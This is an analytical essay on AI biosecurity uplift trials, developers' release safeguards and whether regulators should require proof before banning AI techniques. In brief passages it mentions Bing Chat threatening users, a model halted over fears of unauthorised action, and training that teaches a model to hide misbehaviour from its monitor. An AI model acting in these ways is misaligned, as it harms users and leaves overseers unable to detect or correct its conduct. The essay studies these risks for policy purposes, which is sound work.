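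Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers scan users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and uses more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the model's weights. The classifiers are meant to block long chains of assistance that go beyond what people could do without a language model, rather than requests for a single well-known fact.

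OpenAI took a similar step that July. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, could do this, but as a precaution it treated the system as High. It did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

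Both companies sold their models with protections in place, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust its protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Milder restrictions need less evidence, so "cannot be ruled out" was a reasonable standard for these release conditions. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, its classifiers would block some legitimate questions from biologists until the company relaxed them. A regulator that used the same standard for a list of prohibitions would have kept the whole model off the market without knowing whether it had reached the threshold.

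### How an uplift study works

Benchmarks can show that a model knows a lot about biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It remained unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

To find out, researchers recruit people who resemble the wrongdoers they are worried about, usually novices. They assign each person at random to a group that can use the model as well as the internet, or to one that has only the internet. If people chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled ones might choose the model, and the researchers could mistake their skill for uplift. Both groups then attempt the same proxy task, a safe stand-in for part of the harmful one. Ideally the people who score the results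 don't know which group each participant was in. The simplest measure of the effect is:

Risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 2 means the model doubled the success rate. Because chance affects any trial, researchers also give a confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If the range includes 1, the trial has not found a statistically significant effect.

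Researchers testing whether a model makes misuse easier also have to choose what to compare it with. A model may help much more than a search engine but no more than last year's model, which anyone may already be able to download.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone and without instructions on tasks that together stood in for producing a virus, and they had to work out which materials to use. Half had only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

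Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from a large hindrance to a considerable benefit.

The detailed results are more favourable to the models. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider and significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who drop out. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible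 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that they were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description.

### Larger effects on a screen

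Novices gained much more from models in a study of digital tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer-based design problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with several models. The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

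Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, at 17% compared with 5%. This is a big effect, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An odds ratio compares the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), which always makes an increase look larger than the risk ratio does.

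The design is looser than that of the laboratory trial because only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned, while the ten without a science background alternated between having models and not having them. Models gave no benefit on one task, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Participants scored 53% with models and 58% without them. Models may therefore have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, although an omission in the instructions makes this result less reliable.

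To test a model before release, Amazon asked 527 non-experts to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group each came from.

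Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. The biology comparison, between 49 people who had the model from the start and 90 who began without it, showed no material uplift. Yet experts judged some of the model's instruction to be at expert level in all four domains, so good instruction did not reliably produce better plans.

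Amazon then trained the model further on the radiological problem and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A company can therefore measure some kinds of uplift before release and act on the result, but testing this one model took 527 participants and dozens of specialists.

### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial had too few participants for the low success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. This trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, and earlier hands-on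 studies had at most ten participants in all.

Novices may also be the wrong people to test, because they often can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. People with a few years of training can judge the answers and ask useful follow-up questions. They also start much closer to the goal, so a little help might matter more. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, in an experiment with a biosecurity start-up, made a routine and harmless laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This suggests that models can contribute to laboratory work when somebody competent carries out their suggestions, though the experiment wasn't an uplift trial and had no comparison group.

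The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results did not come out until February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because people are getting better at using models and developers are connecting models to specialised tools.

Opus 4 was one of the models that participants in the same trial could use. The trial provided the best public evidence on whether models of that generation help novices in a laboratory, but its results were inconclusive and arrived nine months after Anthropic had to decide on its safeguards. Waiting for proof of uplift would therefore have delayed that decision beyond the trial's publication.

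### What a positive result leaves open

This evidence comes from proxy tasks rather than real attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested answers on a screen, and the laboratory trial suggests that much of the advantage disappears when people have to do physical work. Even that trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a workplace. Nobody carried out Amazon's plans, so the scores for their chances of success are experts' guesses.

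A ratio can also be alarming even when the absolute chance is small. Suppose a project had three independent steps, and a model raised the chance of completing each from 5% to 17%. The chance of completing all three would rise from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200. The project would be almost 40 times as likely to succeed but would still nearly always fail. An uplift study doesn't measure how many people would try or how much harm a success would do, and whether a restriction is justified depends on both.

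Zhang and colleagues also report, worryingly, that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But many of the questions were ordinary exam questions about sensitive subjects, and a well-designed safeguard might let some of those through. The figure is stronger evidence that the safeguards did not hinder participants in these tests than that they would fail against someone asking for help making a weapon.

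Larger trials, more experienced participants and more realistic tasks can reduce each of these weaknesses. But the most realistic task is also the most dangerous to run, so inferring the risk of a real attack from a proxy will always require judgement. A rule that required proof of uplift would have to specify which proxy is good enough.

### The marginal-risk argument

Some developers argue that a model's dangerous knowledge matters only if it adds to what people can already get. Under this view, known as the marginal-risk position, a restriction needs evidence of harm beyond what existing tools make possible. Reflection AI, an American start-up, applied this position in November 2026 when it released Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss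 of control. A Limited rating means Beam does not materially expand the threats compared with similar open models.

Despite its rating, Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection compared. Expert biologists scored about 31% on questions in their own areas. All 13 models scored higher than the experts, and four others were within a point of Beam. Someone who wanted this kind of help could download a rival model instead, so withholding Beam would have deprived honest users of a useful product and hardly hindered a wrongdoer.

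This is a good argument about a single release, provided the rival models are as useful to a wrongdoer and nobody can withdraw them. It works less well as a rule for the whole industry, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. If developers treated any improvement of less than 10% over the best open model as immaterial, and each new open model were 9% better than the last, no release would count as a material change, but after eight releases the best open model would be about twice as capable as before.

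Companies also disagree about the baseline. Anthropic's safeguards target help beyond what is possible without language models, and Amazon compared its model with a search engine. Reflection compared Beam mainly with other models. On an earlier version of the same pathogen test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 10% with the internet alone and 41% with models. A model like Beam might therefore give considerable uplift on such questions compared with a search engine, even though it gives almost none compared with its rivals. A regulator should compare Beam with its rivals when deciding whether withholding it would help, but should use the search engine as the baseline when deciding whether models of this kind need restricting at all.

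Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments and developers must either show that models do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology or put much stronger guardrails in place before wide release. Like proving that a capability is absent, this is a demanding standard, since even a trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling. The standard is more reasonable if failing to meet it leads to a better filter than if it leads to a ban.

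The case for caution is strongest for open weights, because a developer can't add a classifier to copies that people have already downloaded. The developer has to get the release decision right with the evidence available at the time. Under the marginal-risk position, restricting open-weight releases would require the most evidence, even though they are the hardest to undo.

### Release decisions at the end of 2026

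According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on people who had used Claude for purposes including weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. This shows intent and actual use, which a test can't show. It doesn't show that Claude made misuse easier, because some of these people might have done just as well without it.

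In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has no fixed end date and is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay.

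In 2025 Anthropic was unsure about a model, so it added safeguards and released it. Now it has judged its safeguards inadequate and is holding models back. It did not wait in either case for proof that a model had helped wrongdoers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. If so, a prohibited list that named only capabilities would leave out safeguards, which also affect the risk.

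The pause is still a voluntary condition on release. Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that the company had continued to release new models in recent months. OpenAI, by contrast, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers were worried about what the model might do without authorisation, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

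Amodei wants legislation to make some of this compulsory, including risk assessments and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also favours blocking the training and release of new models until developers have matching safeguards, and suggests that Congress could empower a federal AI centre to decide when such a pause is warranted. The centre would then have to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic had to with Opus 4.

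## Should a ban wait for proof that the technique works?

Anthropic could put safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without much evidence because it could relax them later. A regulator that bans a technique outright imposes a larger burden, so it has more reason to ask for evidence beforehand. People who want proof before a ban may mean proof that the technique does harm or proof that it improves performance. The general arguments about caution mostly concern harm, and they apply to performance only when the improvement is what makes the technique dangerous.

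### What a ban can cost

A ban stops honest users along with everyone else, so Anderljung and Hazell call restrictions on capabilities a blunt tool. Somebody who intervenes later can see what a person did with a model. They also note that if academics lose access to the most advanced models, fewer independent people can look for those models' faults.

A list based on possible harm would also be hard to limit. Anyone can imagine how almost any training method could lead to disaster, and a regulator can't test most of these scenarios. Requiring proof that a technique works would at least keep speculative ideas off the list. But that requirement is a crude filter, because most methods that work are harmless and some that don't work are still dangerous.

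The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a deeper objection to banning things on suspicion when he criticized the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A strong version would prohibit any activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

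Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from unsafe drugs but delays treatment for others who need it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When American regulators tried to ban asbestos, many of the likely substitutes contained known carcinogens. Sunstein argues that people think the principle favors one option because they overlook some of the risks and tend to notice losses more than missed gains.

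AI presents the same difficulty. A ban on models that find security flaws would take a tool away from attackers, but it would leave defenders with more undiscovered flaws. A regulator that followed the strong principle could neither allow such models nor ban them.

This is a good argument against banning a technique out of caution alone, but it doesn't show that regulators should wait for proof, since waiting has risks too. Sunstein thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. For the weak version, he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

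AI researchers had a similar argument over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk. A ban is among the most committal policies. The paper also calls for more research on marginal risk and a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree in advance on what to do if it appears.

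### Why the evidence may come too late

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks altogether. Rare disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings about that launch.

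Companies also hold much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have helped outsiders understand it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against the company in court. If a ban required proof of a performance gain, a developer would have a reason to keep its test results private. Some gains would be easy to establish because companies like to advertise improvements, but companies often keep the methods behind those improvements secret.

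The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same with AI, and they object that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to examine the statement carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

Waiting also has a drawback because technologies become harder to control as they spread. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this as a dilemma in 1980. Early on, people could control a technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale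 it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to remove.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, including keeping alternatives available, managing how much society depends on a technology, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from mistakes. The dilemma affects some AI techniques much more than others. A company can stop using a training method when it builds its next model, but nobody can recall a published method or a model people have already downloaded.

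Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it, much as food law both bans certain ingredients and requires nutrition labels. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to introduce documentation and reporting rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. The two groups therefore disagree less about bans than about what governments should require while they are still uncertain.

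*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by American state committees, found that the reports usually presented AI as unavoidable, gave industry disproportionate influence and hardly considered slowing or refusing adoption. It cites scholars who would first ask what evidence of benefit justifies the spread of AI. On that view, a technique with no proven gain would be the easiest to ban, because society would give up no known benefit. A rule that required proof of enhancement before a ban would instead protect that technique.

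### An illustrative model

The right view depends on where the harm comes from. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Let p be the chance that a technique delivers its gain, B the benefit of that gain to society, H the size of the harm, and C the burden of the ban itself, including enforcement and any useful work it stops, not counting the gain. Assume for now that developers will use the technique unless it is banned.

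In some cases the harm can arise only through the gain. For example, a cheaper training method can't put dangerous models in more hands unless it really is cheaper. Let r be the chance that the technique causes the harm if it works. A ban then prevents an expected harm of p × r × H, gives up an expected benefit of p × B and costs C, so it pays when:

p × (rH − B) > C

Suppose B is 10, H is 100, r is 0.3 and C is 1. A working technique would do 30 units of expected harm and 10 of good. The ban is worthwhile if p is above 0.05.

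In other cases, the harm can arise whether or not the technique works. Training a model against its monitor may hide misbehaviour even if the model gets no better at anything. Let q be the chance of harm in such a case. A ban pays when:

qH > pB + C

If q is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, the ban pays when p is below 0.4.

| Chance that the technique works (p) | Net value of a ban if harm arises only through the gain | Net value of a ban if harm arises either way |
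|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 15 | −4 |

Evidence that a technique works strengthens the case for banning it if the harm depends on the performance gain, but weakens the case if the harm would happen without the gain.

Suppose the law allows a ban only when p is at least 0.95. If the harm depends on the gain, this standard is far too strict. When the technique has an even chance of working, a ban would be worth 9 units, but the regulator could not impose it. If the harm would happen whether or not the technique works, the standard is backwards. It allows a ban only when the technique almost certainly works and the ban would lose at least 5.5 units, and forbids one when the technique probably has no benefit to offset the danger.

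Proof of a performance gain is never enough by itself to justify a ban. A regulator also needs some estimate of how likely the harm is. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected harm of a working technique would only equal its benefit, so a ban would not be worthwhile even if the technique certainly worked. Where the harm arises whether or not the technique works, a ban would be worthwhile regardless of p if q were above 0.11, and would never be worthwhile if q were below 0.01.

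The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a more elaborate model of how fast society should adopt a new technology while it learns about the risks. They find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth should lead to slower adoption. They think damage could rise with productivity because many experts fear misuse or existential risks that would be worse with more capable systems. Their model covers the pace of adoption rather than bans, but it supports the idea that a performance gain can be a reason for restriction when it also increases the danger.

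### Techniques that don't work may disappear anyway

Most developers would drop a training method that didn't improve their models, and banning something that nobody does achieves little. Requiring some evidence of a gain would stop a regulator from wasting effort on failed ideas, which is probably the best argument for the requirement.

The model can take this into account. Let a be the chance that developers keep using the technique if it doesn't work. Where the harm arises either way, a ban pays when:

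qH × (p + (1 − p) × a) > pB + C

If a is 1, the ban is still worthwhile when p is below 0.4. If a is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.2. If a is 0.2 or less, a ban is never worthwhile with these numbers. The technique would mostly be used when it worked, and its benefit would then exceed the harm.

How often people persist with useless techniques therefore matters, and they might do so for several reasons. Managers who buy emotion-recognition software may have no good way to tell that its scores are wrong. Athletes took meldonium without any good trial showing that it helped them. A developer that trains a model against a monitor will see fewer warnings and may conclude that the model has improved. Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to the reward without choosing to, so the lack of a benefit could not have deterred it.

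A technique may also be useless to society but profitable for whoever uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. The companies would decide whether to use it based on their own profit, while B in the model is the benefit to everyone. A regulator that wants to know whether a ban would change anything should therefore find out whether people are using the technique or are likely to, which is more relevant than a performance gain and easier to establish.

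Criminal law offers a different reason not to require success. Anderljung and Hazell observe that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. This supports punishing someone who tries to misuse an AI system and fails. It supports banning a technique less strongly, because the ban would also apply to people who meant no harm.

### What a study is worth when harm is irreversible

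A regulator can also wait for a study before making a final decision. Suppose the harm depends on the performance gain, and the probability p that the technique works is 0.1. If it works, using it does 20 units more expected harm than good, so the expected net harm is 2 units. A permanent ban prevents that harm but imposes a burden of 1 unit, so its net benefit is 1 unit.

Now suppose that a free, accurate study would take a fifth of the time for which the technique is likely to matter, and that the harm, the benefit and the cost of a ban are spread evenly over that time. The regulator could permit the technique during the study and ban it only if it worked. There is a 10% chance that it works, in which case the later ban prevents 16 units of net harm and costs 0.8 units. This plan is worth 1.52 units on average, more than the permanent ban, because the regulator usually finds that no ban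 is needed.

The calculation changes if the harm is irreversible. If releasing the technique once made all the later harm unavoidable, a ban after the study would accomplish nothing, so permitting the technique in the meantime would be worth 0. A temporary ban does better. It costs 0.2 while the study runs, and the remaining 0.8 only if the technique works, so the expected cost is 0.28 and the plan is worth 1.72:

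| Decision | Value if the harm can be stopped later | Value if the harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban now | 1 | 1 |
| Permit during the study, then ban if it works | 1.52 | 0 |
| Ban during the study, then lift if it doesn't work | 1.72 | 1.72 |

Real studies cost money and can be wrong. A temporary ban has this advantage only if researchers can do the study during the ban. If proving a gain requires creating the dangerous method, as it could under the draft superintelligence treaty, the study itself may cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent.

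Some harms also become visible only when many people use a technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, delay postpones the benefits without revealing the dangers, so faster adoption may be better. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

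Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse the adoption later. The argument is therefore more convincing for a homework assistant, which a school can stop using, than for a downloadable model that helps people design pathogens. It also applies less to techniques whose dangers researchers can measure in a laboratory, such as training that defeats a monitor.

### Temporary bans and other middle courses

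A temporary ban should have an expiry date, because a pause can last much longer than anyone intended, as the American pause on funding for certain virus research did. Emergency changes under the draft superintelligence treaty would lapse unless they were approved.

An expiry date also makes the regulator reconsider a ban when the facts have changed, but the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the ban ends unless the regulator proves harm, developers can withhold their data and wait. If it continues until developers prove safety, it may never end, because it is hard to show that a capability is absent. A legislature could reduce both problems by allowing one renewal, paying for the study at the start, and extending the ban for any company that refuses to provide its data.

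A milder option is to monitor a technique without banning it, as WADA already does with some substances that aren't on its prohibited list. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures that would give governments more evidence without requiring them to decide first which risks are real. For example, developers would register their most advanced models, pay for independent risk assessments and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five, while the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since made incident reporting compulsory.

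Companies might object that governments will later use the information to justify bans. Casper and colleagues reply that any such ban would result from evidence that persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. The more serious weakness is that monitoring doesn't prevent harm. It is reasonable when a government can still act after the first signs of harm, but a poor substitute for a temporary ban when the first release can't be undone.

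*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns officials against dismissing a harm because the data are incomplete, and against claiming more certainty than the data allow. It treats media reports as a possible early warning, although they are not a complete measure of harm. Officials could use incident reports in the same way, to decide which techniques to study first.

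Research exemptions can reduce the drawbacks of a temporary or permanent ban by letting researchers continue to study the banned technique. For drug-discovery models, Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping the model on its owner's servers and blocking outputs above a certain level of toxicity. Scientists who need those outputs to develop countermeasures could apply for approval, and the owner could keep a record of who generated what.

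Such an exemption works best when the researchers can keep dangerous results secret. The owner of a drug-discovery model can limit who sees a list of toxins, but a more efficient training method may be simple enough to describe in a conversation. For general training methods, a regulator might permit only small experiments by a few approved teams.
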